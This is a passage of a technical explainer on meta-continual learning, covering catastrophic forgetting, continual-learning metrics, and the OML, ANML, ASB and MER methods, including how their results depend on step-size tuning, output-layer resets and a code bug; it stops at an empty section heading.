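# Meta-continual learning: training a learning rule on task sequences, and whether it works on sequences it has not seen

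## Continual learning, meta-learning and what counts as an unseen task sequence

In continual learning, a model learns a stream of tasks in order, with little or no access to earlier data. Neural networks are bad at this because their performance on earlier tasks tends to drop sharply when they train on a new one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers designed most remedies by hand. Meta-continual learning instead trains part of the learning procedure on many practice task sequences, then tests it on new ones. Since 2019 researchers have tried this with image classifiers, with Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) and lately with memory systems for language-model agents. The usefulness of a trained procedure depends on how much a new sequence can differ from the practice ones before the procedure stops working, and a sequence can be new in several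 different ways.

### Forgetting with two tasks

Suppose a small network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and then 2s from 3s without access to the 0s and 1s. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the error on the current images. During the second task, the 0s and 1s do not count toward the error, so training can change the weights the network used to recognize them, even if it gets worse at doing so. None of the new images are labeled 0 or 1 either, so an easy way to lower the error is to stop giving those answers. The network soon labels a 0 as a 2 or a 3.

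The same network learns both tasks if their images arrive mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). They also recount that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the forgetting would be mild, because many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting.

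Large pretrained models can also suffer from catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the language model Qwen3 lost 32.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the baseline training run moved on to medical exam questions. But *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) describes robot-control models that learned tasks one after another with little forgetting. The method combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Removing any one of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back.

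### The same digits in different settings

In the domain-incremental setting, every task uses the same output labels, but the kind of input changes. For example, a model might learn to recognise objects indoors and then the same objects outdoors. In the class-incremental setting, each task adds new classes, and the model must choose among all the classes so far. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compares the two on the same data, along with an easier task-incremental setting in which the model is also told at test time which task each input belongs to.

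They cut the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the class-incremental version the model chooses among all ten digits. In the domain-incremental version it always gives one of the same two answers; if the pairs are 0/1, 2/3 and so on, the question is whether the digit is even or odd. In the task-incremental version it only has to choose within a known pair. Final accuracy, in per cent over all five tasks, came out like this:

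| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All tasks trained together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The 19.9% is almost exactly the score of a network that gets the last two digits right and the other eight wrong. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, works well in the first column but barely helps in the last. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because class-incremental learning requires the model to tell a 1 from a 2 although the two never appeared in the same task, and protecting old weights provides no way to make that comparison. Replay does, because the model trains on old digits from the replay buffer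 (the store of past examples) together with new ones.

### Accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer

The usual measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task they test the model on all $T$ tasks, which fills a table of accuracies: $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. With $\bar b_i$ for the accuracy of an untrained network on task $i$, the three measures are

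$$\text{ACC}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i})\qquad \text{FWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}(R_{i-1,i}-\bar b_i)$$

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer (BWT) is the change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model learned them, so a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) is how much learning earlier tasks improves accuracy on a new task before the model trains on it. In the two-task example, suppose accuracy on 0-versus-1 falls from 98% to 10% while accuracy on the second task reaches 97%. Then ACC is 53.5% and BWT is −88 points.

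None of the three is safe to read alone. A model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same ACC as one with the scores reversed, van de Ven and colleagues note, though the former forgot everything and the latter learned nothing new. Backward transfer has its own trap: a model that never learned a task has nothing to lose on it. The definitions tie the two together, since

$$\text{ACC}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{i,i}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

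*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, an older language model, forgot 19.9 points on average when training changed all its weights, and only 0.6 with LoRA. Final average accuracy was 64.5% with full training and 59.5% with LoRA. The forgetting figure covers three earlier tasks, so $T$ is 4. If forgetting means the drop in accuracy since the model was trained on each task, accuracy just after training must have averaged about 79% with full training and 60% with LoRA. On that definition, LoRA had lower final accuracy because it learned the tasks less well to begin with, even though it forgot very little.

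The usual measure of forward transfer is trivially zero when every task brings new labels, because a model can't give the right label before it has seen an example of it. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* and propose testing after a handful of examples instead. Given five examples of an old task, networks that had fallen to near chance after plain sequential training recovered much of their accuracy and came close to networks that had replayed stored data throughout. The gain was much bigger than on tasks the networks had never trained on, so some of the "forgotten" knowledge must still have been in the weights. But this is a weaker achievement than keeping all tasks available at once, because the network sees new examples of a task just before being tested on it.

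### A learner with parameters of its own

In ordinary continual learning a person picks the update rule and the rule stays as it is. Lee, Son and Kim (2023), in *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling*, write the rule as a function with adjustable parameters. Let $f_\theta$ be the model, which maps an input $x$ to an output $y$. A learner $H_\eta$ takes one example and the current model, and returns an updated model:

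$$f_{\theta_t}=H_\eta\big((x_t,y_t),\,f_{\theta_{t-1}}\big)$$

Plain gradient descent is one such learner, and its $\eta$ might contain only the step size and the starting weights. In other methods, $\eta$ includes a whole network that turns images into features, or all the weights of a sequence model.

An episode $\mathcal D$ consists of a training stream $\mathcal D^{\text{train}}$ and a test set $\mathcal D^{\text{test}}$ that covers every task in the stream. The inner loop applies $H_\eta$ to the stream, example by example, until it ends with a model $f_{\theta_T}$, where $T$ now counts examples. The outer loop measures the loss of that final model on the test set and moves $\eta$ to reduce it:

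$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\beta\,\nabla_\eta\,\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta_T},\mathcal D^{\text{test}}\big)$$

with $\beta$ the outer step size. Then comes another episode with other tasks. When meta-training ends, $\eta$ stays fixed, and the result is a learned learning rule ready for meta-testing.

A rule that learns the last task well but forgets the first nineteen gets a high loss on the test set, and the outer loop changes $\eta$ to reduce that loss, so nobody has to specify how to protect old knowledge. This takes a lot of computation. If the inner loop consists of gradient steps, the outer gradient has to pass back through all of them, and every intermediate version of the weights must stay in memory. Lee and colleagues could not run one of the methods they compared on 100-task episodes for this reason. Practice sequences therefore tend to be short, which is a problem if the real stream is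 long.

### Building one episode from Omniglot

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each character. Lee and colleagues use 963 characters from 30 alphabets for meta-training and the other 660, from 20 alphabets, for meta-testing.

1. Draw 20 characters at random from the 963. Each character counts as one task.
2. Draw ten images of each, five for the training stream (hence "five-shot") and five for the test set.
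3. Give each character one of 20 arbitrary labels, chosen afresh for this episode, so that a label from an earlier episode is no help.
4. Pass the hundred training images to the learner one at a time: all five of the first character, then all five of the second, with no going back.
5. Test the final model on the other hundred images. It must pick one of the 20 labels without any hint about the task, so a guess is wrong 95% of the time.

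This is a small class-incremental problem. Meta-training runs for 50,000 outer steps of 16 episodes each, or 800,000 episodes in total. Meta-testing uses 1,024 episodes built in the same way from the 660 other characters.

How well a learner does on unseen episodes seems to depend on the total number of different classes its practice episodes draw from. There are about $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 characters out of 963, so the learner will almost never see the same set twice. But all those episodes reuse the same 19,260 images, and a flexible learner can overfit to them. The resulting gap between performance on meta-training episodes and on meta-test episodes is called meta-overfitting. One of the sequence models in the comparison had an error of 0.0% on Omniglot practice episodes and 36.0% on test episodes. With a Chinese handwriting collection that supplied more than 6,000 practice characters,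 the same model's errors were 0.4% and 0.7%.

Even so, this is a mild test. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that practice and test episodes come from the same distribution, and the construction nearly guarantees it, since the available classes are split into two groups and every episode is built by the same recipe. Omniglot's split is a little stricter than most because it keeps each alphabet entirely within one group, but the test episodes still have 20 tasks, five images per task, the same drawing style and the same kind of labels. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, a survey by Son, Lee and Kim (2023), reports that most work makes this assumption, and that researchers may relax it as long as the two sets of episodes "share key characteristics". The survey doesn't specify which characteristics, and a general answer would be hard to give because it depends on what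 the outer loop has built into $\eta$.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction in its theory, between error on new tasks from the training environment and error on tasks from a different target environment. A small meta-overfitting gap is evidence about the first kind of error but little evidence about the second.

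### Four ways for a sequence to be unseen

Suppose the Omniglot learner is finished and $\eta$ is frozen. A tester can now change four things about the sequence.

The standard test uses new classes from the same dataset, in this case the 660 reserved characters, so a learner can't pass by memorising the answers. A learner that fails this test is unlikely to succeed on other kinds of unseen sequence.

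A test sequence might be longer than the practice sequences, with 100 characters instead of 20, or have more examples, with fifty images of each character instead of five. Success at this is length generalisation. A method can easily be credited with this by mistake. Lee and colleagues report results on 100-task episodes, but their practice episodes also had 100 tasks. The results show that a learner can be trained for long streams, but not whether one trained on 20 tasks would still work after 80 more. Inamdar and colleagues complain that many methods combining meta-learning with continual learning have only been tested on sequences of fewer than ten tasks.

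*New datasets.* After practice on Omniglot characters, the stream might contain photographs of animals. Domain generalisation means working on a kind of data that no practice episode contained. It is easily confused with the domain-incremental setting, where the kind of input changes from task to task within an episode and the practice episodes may contain such changes. A trained feature extractor seems especially vulnerable to new kinds of data, since features that separate pen strokes may not separate dogs from foxes.

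A task sequence can be unseen because its setting has changed, even if the images are the same. The label scheme might switch from class-incremental to domain-incremental, task boundaries might disappear so that one task fades into the next, or old tasks might return. Van de Ven and colleagues describe such streams by drawing each example in the batch at time $t$ from a mixture $\sum_c p_c^{t}\,\mathcal D_c$, where $\mathcal D_c$ is the data of task $c$ and the probabilities $p_c^{t}$ may shift gradually or return to earlier values. (They let the probabilities differ even between examples in one batch.) In the Omniglot episode, one task has probability 1 at any moment, and once its probability drops to 0 it stays there. A learner trained only on such streams has had no practice with returning tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out similar problems with hand-designed methods. Some need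 a clear task boundary to know when to update their buffer or save a copy of the model, and for many it is unclear how they would benefit from seeing a task again.

In the MNIST table, changing the setting lowers the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation from 99.1% to 20.6% on the same images. That method has no trained learning rule, so the drop doesn't predict how meta-continual learning would perform, but it does show that the four changes aren't ordered from easy to hard. The changes can also occur together. OSAKA, a benchmark whose test stream contains tasks from outside the training distribution, changes the data and the setting at once.

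### Neighbouring problems with similar names

The survey by Son and colleagues classifies these methods by which loop contains the stream. In meta-continual learning, the inner loop is a stream of changing tasks, while the outer loop can draw practice episodes in any order, as with Omniglot. Continual meta-learning puts the changing stream in the outer loop, so the learner may forget *how to learn*. In their example, the dynamics of an agent's environment keep changing, and when old dynamics return, the agent should readapt much faster than it would from scratch. Online meta-learning also has a stream of episodes in the outer loop, but it aims to get better at each new task as it arrives and has no separate meta-test set.

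The standard example of online meta-learning is the work of Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*. In each round a task arrives, the model adapts to it by an update $U_t$ such as a gradient step, and the loss $f_t$ after adaptation counts as the score. Their algorithm, follow the meta-leader, then picks the starting weights that would have worked best, after adaptation, on all tasks so far:

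$$\mathbf w_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\mathbf w}\sum_{k=1}^{t}f_k\big(U_k(\mathbf w)\big)$$

They tested it on MNIST digits with 7 background colours, 2 sizes and 4 rotations, which makes 56 tasks of 900 images each. The model needed fewer and fewer images to reach 90% accuracy on each new task. $\text{FWT}$ doesn't measure this kind of forward transfer, because it appears only after some training on the new task. However, the algorithm keeps the data from every past task, so forgetting never becomes an issue, and the experiment doesn't test how well the method would work without that data.

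The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp. Son and colleagues reserve "online" for a stream of episodes whose distribution stays fixed, whereas Finn and colleagues present their method as one for changing distributions. The survey by Son and colleagues notes that the two cases can be hard to tell apart when there are few episodes, and suggests looking at how a paper evaluates its learner. It uses a separate term, continual bi-level learning, for methods that adjust the learning rule during a single continual learning stream, with no practice episodes beforehand. The abbreviation OML can stand for online meta-learning, but it is also the usual name of online-aware meta-learning, a meta-continual learning method from 2019.

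## OML and ANML: features trained so that gradient descent forgets less

Online-aware meta-learning (OML) trains the learner's features in the outer loop and leaves the update rule unchanged. During the stream, the learner uses ordinary gradient descent, the same method that led to forgetting the 0s and 1s. Javed and White (2019) introduced OML in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, added a second network and called the result ANML, for "a neuromodulated meta-learning algorithm". They tested it on sequences of up to 600 new characters, and it seemed to beat OML by a wide margin, though most of that margin later turned out to have little to do with the second network.

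### A frozen encoder and a small trainable network

OML cuts the model in two. An encoder $\phi_\theta$ turns an image into a list of features, and a small prediction network $g_W$ turns the features into class scores:

$$f_{W,\theta}(x)=g_W(\phi_\theta(x))$$

In the inner loop, gradient descent changes only $W$. The outer loop updates the encoder weights $\theta$, which stay fixed during meta-testing. For Omniglot, the encoder has six convolutional layers and the prediction network has two fully connected layers.

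Write $U(W,\theta,\mathcal S)$ for the prediction weights after one pass over a stream $\mathcal S$, with one gradient step per example. The objective is

$$\min_{W,\theta}\;\sum_{\mathcal T}\sum_{\mathcal S\sim\mathcal T}\mathcal L_{\mathcal T}\big(U(W,\theta,\mathcal S),\,\theta\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathcal T}$ is the error on all of problem $\mathcal T$, including classes that appeared early in the stream. The learned parameters $\eta$ are therefore the encoder weights and the starting values of the prediction weights. The step size stays in human hands, which matters later.

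A stream of 200 characters with five images each has 1,000 inner steps. Differentiating through all of them was too expensive, so Javed and White shortened the chain for Omniglot. In the approximation that Beaulieu and colleagues took over from OML, each outer-loop step practises just one class:

```
given: encoder weights θ, starting prediction weights W
draw one practice class c and k of its images, x_1 ... x_k
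draw a "remember set" R of images from all practice classes
W_0 ← W, but with random output weights for class c
for j = 1 ... k:                      (inner loop, θ fixed)
    W_j ← W_{j-1} − α · ∇_W loss(x_j, c; θ, W_{j-1})
L ← loss on x_1 ... x_k and R, using θ and W_k
(θ, W) ← (θ, W) − β · ∇_{θ,W} L       (through all k steps)
```

Beaulieu and colleagues use 20 images of the new class and a remember set of 64 images. The loss is high if the 20 updates were too few to learn the new character or if they made the network worse at classifying old ones. After the outer step, the program discards $W_k$ and starts the next round from the updated $W$.

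The gradient in the last line has to account for how a change in the starting point would have changed every later update. For the prediction weights this gives a product of $k$ matrices,

$$\frac{\partial W_k}{\partial W_0}=(I-\alpha H_k)\cdots(I-\alpha H_1)$$

where $H_j$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at step $j$. Hence the name "second-order gradients", and hence most of the cost in time and memory.

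Meta-training sequences are at most one class long, and the remember set represents everything the learner might forget. A test on 600 classes is therefore much longer, but it is somewhat less of a jump than it seems because the outer loop always tests the learner on the new class together with a sample from 963 others.

### Why the features interfere less

Suppose the prediction network is a single linear layer with a weight vector $w_c$ for each class. One gradient step on an image $x$ of class $y$ changes the score of class $c$ on some other image $x'$ by

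$$\Delta s_c(x')=\alpha\,\big(\mathbb 1[c=y]-p_c(x)\big)\;\phi_\theta(x)\cdot\phi_\theta(x')$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to class $c$. The last factor measures how far the two images share features. If they share none, learning $x$ has no effect at all on the answer for $x'$. If they share many, every step on the new character raises its score on the old one too and lowers the old character's own score. Gradient descent can't alter that factor while the encoder is frozen, but the outer loop can. It lowers the loss by giving different characters features that overlap little, while images of the same character must still overlap or the learner would not generalise from 15 images to a sixteenth.

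Javed and White describe this geometrically. Each task has a set of prediction weights that solve it. With a bad encoder, these sets lie at angles where a step towards one leads away from another. Javed and White want an encoder that makes the sets parallel, so that progress on one task helps the next, or perpendicular, so that it does no harm.

OML learned sparse features, meaning that only a few are active for any one image, although its objective has no term that rewards sparsity. On average, 3.8% of the features were non-zero for an image, compared with 38% after ordinary pretraining on the same characters. If characters activated features independently of each other, two characters would share about 0.14% of the features with OML and 14% with ordinary pretraining. Every OML feature was active for at least one image.

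Sparsity by itself is not enough. Javed and White also tried a method that explicitly penalizes dense features. When they pushed it down to 4.9% of features active, about 14% of its features were dead. Its most accurate version had 15% of features active.

They then tested the features on streams of 50 new characters, with 15 training images and 5 test images of each. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. In the first column, the whole network was pretrained in the ordinary way and keeps learning during the stream. In the other two columns, the encoder is frozen.

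| Training on the stream | All weights trained | Ordinary features, frozen | OML features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, one image at a time | 4.6 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| In order, with 200 stored images for replay | 52.6 | 36.7 | 68.2 |
| Shuffled | 54.0 | 54.3 | 75.1 |

Plain gradient descent with OML features did better than replay without them. Part of the gain comes from OML features being better for learning a character from a few examples, since they are also about 21 points better when the images arrive shuffled (bottom row). They also reduce forgetting. Going from shuffled to ordered training lowers accuracy by 33 points with ordinary features and by 10 with OML. Adding elastic weight consolidation to OML made no difference (64.4%).

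Javed and White also tried removing the split between encoder and prediction network. They trained only the starting weights and let the inner loop update every layer, as in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method for learning from few examples. This worked much worse. Their explanation is that gradient descent on a stream of near-identical images changes the early layers to suit those images, which also changes everything built on those layers.

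### ANML and 600 characters in a row

ANML replaces OML's fixed encoder with two networks side by side. One is a normal image classifier. The other, the neuromodulatory network, looks at the same image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each of the classifier's features. The final layer receives the product:

$$\tilde h(x)=m(x)\odot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ are the features, $m(x)$ the gate values, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The gate can only shrink a feature. In the formula for interference, $\tilde h(x)\cdot\tilde h(x')$ replaces the feature overlap, so a closed gate keeps a feature out of the answer and keeps the final-layer weights attached to it from changing.

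Beaulieu and colleagues argue that earlier brain-inspired methods controlled only how a network learns and neglected how it produces its output. In their example, an agent stores chess and cycling in separate parts of its network, so learning one never overwrites the other. The agent will still do badly at both if both parts send commands to the muscles at once.

Meta-training ran for 20,000 outer steps of the kind shown above. At meta-testing, the learner received 600 of the reserved characters one after another, with 15 images of each, and took one gradient step per image, updating only the final layer. Of these 9,000 updates, 8,985 came after the last image of the first character. The model then had to classify five other images of each character, choosing among all 600 characters.

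ANML reached 63.8% accuracy. OML reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when only the last of its two prediction layers was trained. ANML did better than chance on 99.3% of the classes, including many it had last seen thousands of updates earlier. It reached 71% when the same images were shuffled, so training on them in order reduced its accuracy by a tenth. The relative reduction was 27% for the one-layer version of OML, 70% for the two-layer version, and 99% for a network with ordinary pretrained features. An untrained network given 20 shuffled passes through the images reached 61.8%, slightly below ANML after one ordered pass.

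Gating reduced the share of ANML's features that were active for an average image from 53% to 5.9%. OML's features were even sparser, at 3.9%, but OML forgot more in this test. Beaulieu and colleagues conclude that sparse features alone can't explain why ANML forgot less.

### The bug in the OML code

That comparison has a problem because the OML code computed the meta-gradients incorrectly at the time. The code's change log, copied on Ecosyste.ms, records a fix for this major bug on 5 July 2020, some months after the ANML paper appeared. With the bug fixed and a single linear layer as the prediction network, OML gets the same results as ANML without a gating network. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, cite this as their reason for using OML alone to represent both methods in their comparison.

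Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023), three of whom had worked on ANML, came to much the same conclusion in *Reset It and Forget It* by removing the gate. ANML got 67% on 600 characters with or without it. The version without the gate has fewer parameters and trains all its layers in both loops, so it also lacks OML's split between layers that change during practice and layers that stay fixed.

The 45-point gap between ANML and OML is therefore poor evidence for gating, since it probably reflects the faulty gradients and the extra trainable layer. *Generative vs Discriminative* (Banayeeanzade, Mirzaiezadeh and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the rival method GeMCL, still reported the old OML figure of about 21% on Omniglot in its supplement after the fix. Javed and White also measured sparsity before the fix, and the corrected encoder may well have a different share of active features.

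### A learning rate chosen for each stream

Neither OML nor ANML learns the step size $\alpha$ it uses on a new stream. Javed and White tried ten values, from 0.3 down to 0.00001, on one validation stream and used the best for 50 others. Beaulieu and colleagues searched for a new step size at each of the ten sequence lengths they tested, which ranged from 10 to 600 characters. Each point on their curve of accuracy against length therefore comes from a separately tuned learner, so the curve does not show how well a learner tuned at one length generalises to others.

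The best step size depends on the length of the stream because each update disturbs the scores of old classes by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, and these disturbances accumulate. A small step keeps the first character from being forgotten over 9,000 updates, but if the step is too small, 15 images will not be enough to learn the last character. In real use, the length of the stream is often unknown, and the learner cannot run through it ten times to choose a step size.

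In the supplement to the GeMCL paper, Banayeeanzade and colleagues object that OML and ANML do this search on meta-test data and repeat it even after small changes, such as a different number of classes or images. They also measured how much the choice matters, using a simplified learner modelled on OML. Its accuracy in per cent on 600 Omniglot characters was:

| Step size tuned for | Tested in order | Tested shuffled |
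|---|---|---|
| Ordered streams | 61.9 | 74.5 |
| Shuffled data | 46.6 | 82.9 |

Using the wrong step size lowered accuracy on ordered streams by 15 points, with the encoder trained the same way and the test characters drawn from the same set. On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on ordered streams fell from 31.1% to 22.3%.

The learned features transfer, at least to new characters, though it is less clear that the whole rule does if someone must retune its step size for each new stream. The search sets only that step size, and a single number can't hold the identities of 600 characters. Networks without meta-training collapsed on long sequences even with this search. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the step size once, on validation classes, and kept it for other numbers of classes and images. Their 61.9% in the table is therefore evidence that an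 OML-like learner can handle new characters without tuning on the test data.

The original experiments don't show that the whole procedure transfers, because a person adjusted $\alpha$, which is part of the procedure, after meta-training had ended. Their accuracies are best read as what the features allow when someone picks a good step size. The table also suggests that $\alpha$ needs to change between the ordered and shuffled settings. According to the OML change log, the bug fix made training less sensitive to such choices, but this applies to the learning rates in meta-training, and someone still has to pick a step size for a new stream.

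### Resetting the last layer

Before the inner loop starts, the pseudocode sets the output weights for class $c$ to random values. Javed and White added this step because a model that already recognises a character makes almost no error on it, so the inner gradients vanish and the outer loop has nothing to learn from. They said OML worked about as well without the step. Beaulieu and colleagues kept it, partly because every class in meta-testing is new and starts without useful output weights.

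Frati and colleagues found that this step matters a great deal. They call it "zapping" and built a training procedure around it that has no second-order gradients. Their procedure, alternating sequential and batch learning (ASB), begins like the pseudocode, with a reset and then a series of single-image steps on one class. Then it takes an ordinary training step on a mixed batch and simply carries on from there. With $\psi$ for all the weights of the network, the two kinds of outer step are

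$$\text{with meta-gradients: }\;\psi\leftarrow\psi_0-\beta\,\nabla_{\psi_0}\mathcal L(\psi_k)\qquad\text{ASB: }\;\psi\leftarrow\psi_k-\beta\,\nabla_{\psi_k}\mathcal L(\psi_k)$$

The first rewinds to the start of the inner loop and differentiates through it. The second does neither, so strictly speaking it has no inner or outer loop.

For the test they froze the features, put a new random linear layer on top, and trained that layer on a stream of unseen classes, one image at a time. The Omniglot stream had 600 characters with 15 images each, and the Mini-ImageNet stream had 20 classes with 30 images each. Final accuracy, in per cent:

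| Pretraining | Omniglot, no reset | Omniglot, reset | Mini-ImageNet, no reset | Mini-ImageNet, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffled batches | 42.0 | 56.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| ASB | 42.6 | 57.0 | 22.0 | 30.2 |
| ASB with meta-gradients | 42.2 | 67.6 | 21.0 | 23.3 |

On Omniglot, second-order gradients without the reset were no better than ordinary pretraining. Adding only the reset to ordinary pretraining gained about 14 points, and adding meta-gradients to ASB with resets gained another 11. Frati and colleagues conclude that resetting accounts for most of the improvement in earlier work, which fits these numbers. They also claim that second-order gradients aren't needed to match the earlier results, but this is less convincing for Omniglot, where accuracy was 57% without them and 67.6% with them.

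On the photographs, by contrast, resets hardly helped ordinary pretraining, whose accuracy stayed near the 5% expected from guessing. Practising one class at a time more than tripled that accuracy. Adding meta-gradients to the version with resets made it worse. Optimisation may have failed, because that model reached only 17.1% on its own pretraining classes and its results varied widely between runs.

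The 42.0% in the first row also changes how the ANML result looks. In the experiments of Beaulieu and colleagues, ordinary pretrained features were nearly worthless after 600 characters. Frati and colleagues used another network and trained a single fresh layer on top of it, which is probably the reason theirs did so much better. Against this stronger baseline, the benefit of the full meta-training procedure is about 25 points instead of more than 60. (They report the best of seven learning rates for each method, so the earlier reservation about tuning applies here as well.)

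These results suggest that the outer loop learned something fairly modest. Only the features remain from pretraining in Frati and colleagues' test, which discards the starting prediction weights, chooses the step size by search and updates by plain gradient descent. After a reset during pretraining, the gradient adjusts the encoder's features to suit a randomly initialised classifier. A new stream also starts with such a classifier, so thousands of resets make the encoder good at supporting new ones. Resets help outside continual learning too. When the new Omniglot characters arrived in shuffled batches and all layers could learn, resets raised accuracy from about 69% to 78%, with or without meta-gradients. Meta-gradients added nothing in that setting, but they added 11 points on the ordered stream, so they do seem to have taught the encoder something specific to learning in sequence, at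 least for handwriting.

Much of the protection against forgetting comes from the designers' choice to freeze the encoder. When Frati and colleagues let all the weights change during the ordered Omniglot stream, the best method's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 40.3%.

Resetting also raised the accuracy of a larger network, the standard image classifier VGG-16, on new classes from 22.7% to 33.1%. That test used 20 similar photographs for each class, and ordinary fine-tuning rather than a stream. No direct follow-up on longer or more varied streams seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) cites the study, but is about keeping reinforcement learners able to learn new tasks.

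All the streams so far came from the dataset that supplied the practice classes. If the features are what carries over, a new kind of image should be harder than a new character. Irie and colleagues ran a published OML model, trained on Omniglot, on the five pairs of MNIST digits in the class-incremental setting. It scored 24.9% after they retuned the learning rate and 34.2% after they also tuned the number of training steps, compared with about 20% for plain sequential training. This surprised them because models that learn from a few examples usually transfer easily from Omniglot to MNIST when forgetting isn't an issue. They suspect that the model was overtuned to its practice data or that its frozen encoder generalises badly.

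## La-MAML and other methods that learn step sizes during the stream

With OML and ANML, a person has to pick a step size for each new stream. Other methods adjust the learner while the real stream is running, and most of them have no practice episodes. Their outer loop uses the same tasks that the model has to learn, with examples of earlier tasks drawn from a replay buffer. Since meta-training and meta-testing are then a single run, generalisation means that what the outer loop learned from the first tasks helps with the later ones.

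### A small network that chooses each update

The earliest of these methods still had a practice phase. Vuorio, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Meta Continual Learning*, trained a small network $h_\phi$ to decide how far each weight of a classifier should move. When the classifier goes from task $j-1$ to task $j$, each weight changes by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,h_\phi\big(g^{*}_{j-1},\,g_j,\,\theta^{*}_{j-1},\,\theta\big)$$

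Here $g_j$ is the gradient on the new task, $\theta^{*}_{j-1}$ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task, and $g^{*}_{j-1}$ is the average squared gradient at that point, a rough measure of how much the previous task depends on the weight. Elastic weight consolidation turns a similar measure into a hand-written penalty. Vuorio and colleagues instead learned how to use it, by training $\phi$ in the outer loop to reduce the loss on the old and new tasks together.

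The update network has two layers of ten neurons and updates one weight at a time. It was trained on MNIST digits with their pixels rearranged by a fixed random permutation, then tested on new permutations. A classifier that used it to learn five digits and then the other five reached 82.3% accuracy over all ten. Gradient descent with a tuned step size reached 71.3%, elastic weight consolidation 52.7%, and the best hand-designed method 94.1%. On a sequence of three permutations, the update network reached 95.5%, the same as tuned gradient descent but below elastic weight consolidation's 98.2%.

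This is a very mild test of generalisation because pixel order makes no difference to a fully connected network with random starting weights, so a new permutation is statistically the same problem as the old one. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that their update network could exploit such similarities, and leave generalisation to future work. The update network also takes only the immediately preceding task into account, and no sequence had more than three tasks.

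### Gradient alignment in Meta-Experience Replay

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, did away with the practice phase. Their method, Meta-Experience Replay (MER), starts from what a gradient step on one example does to another. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients on examples $i$ and $j$, a step of size $\alpha$ on $i$ changes the loss on $j$ by about $-\alpha\,g_i\cdot g_j$. A positive dot product means that learning $i$ also helps with $j$, and a negative one means that it interferes. So they want weights that minimise

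$$L_i+L_j-\alpha\,g_i\cdot g_j$$

over pairs of examples from the whole stream. The gradient of the last term contains second derivatives, which are expensive to compute, but a series of ordinary gradient steps produces them as a side effect. After a step on $i$, the gradient on $j$ is about $g_j-\alpha H_j g_i$, where $H_j$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on $j$. Averaged over both orders of the two examples, the extra part is

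$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(H_j g_i+H_i g_j)=-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

and descending along it increases the dot product.

For each new example, MER draws several small batches from the buffer, adds the new example to each, and takes one gradient step per example. It then moves the weights from their starting values part of the way to where the steps ended. This move comes from Reptile, a relative of MAML that needs less compute. MER fills the buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in it.

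Riemer and colleagues checked whether the gradients really aligned. They measured the mean dot product between gradients on incoming examples and on randomly chosen past ones:

| Stream | Plain replay | MER |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixel permutations | −0.57 | +0.04 |
| 20 rotations | −1.65 | +0.02 |
| 100 pixel permutations | −1.28 | +0.13 |

On average, learning new examples stopped interfering with old ones, but it hardly helped with them either. The network had not seen the incoming examples before, so this is some evidence that the alignment carries over to later data.

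MER also improved final accuracy, especially with small buffers. On 20 rotations of MNIST with 1,000 images each, it got 89.6% with 5,120 stored images and 77.4% with 200. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which alters any new gradient that would raise the loss on stored examples, got 87.6% and 67.4% with the same buffer sizes. On 100 permutations of MNIST with 500 stored images, MER got 47.4%, compared with 32.1% for GEM and 32.6% for plain sequential training.

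### A learning rate for every weight

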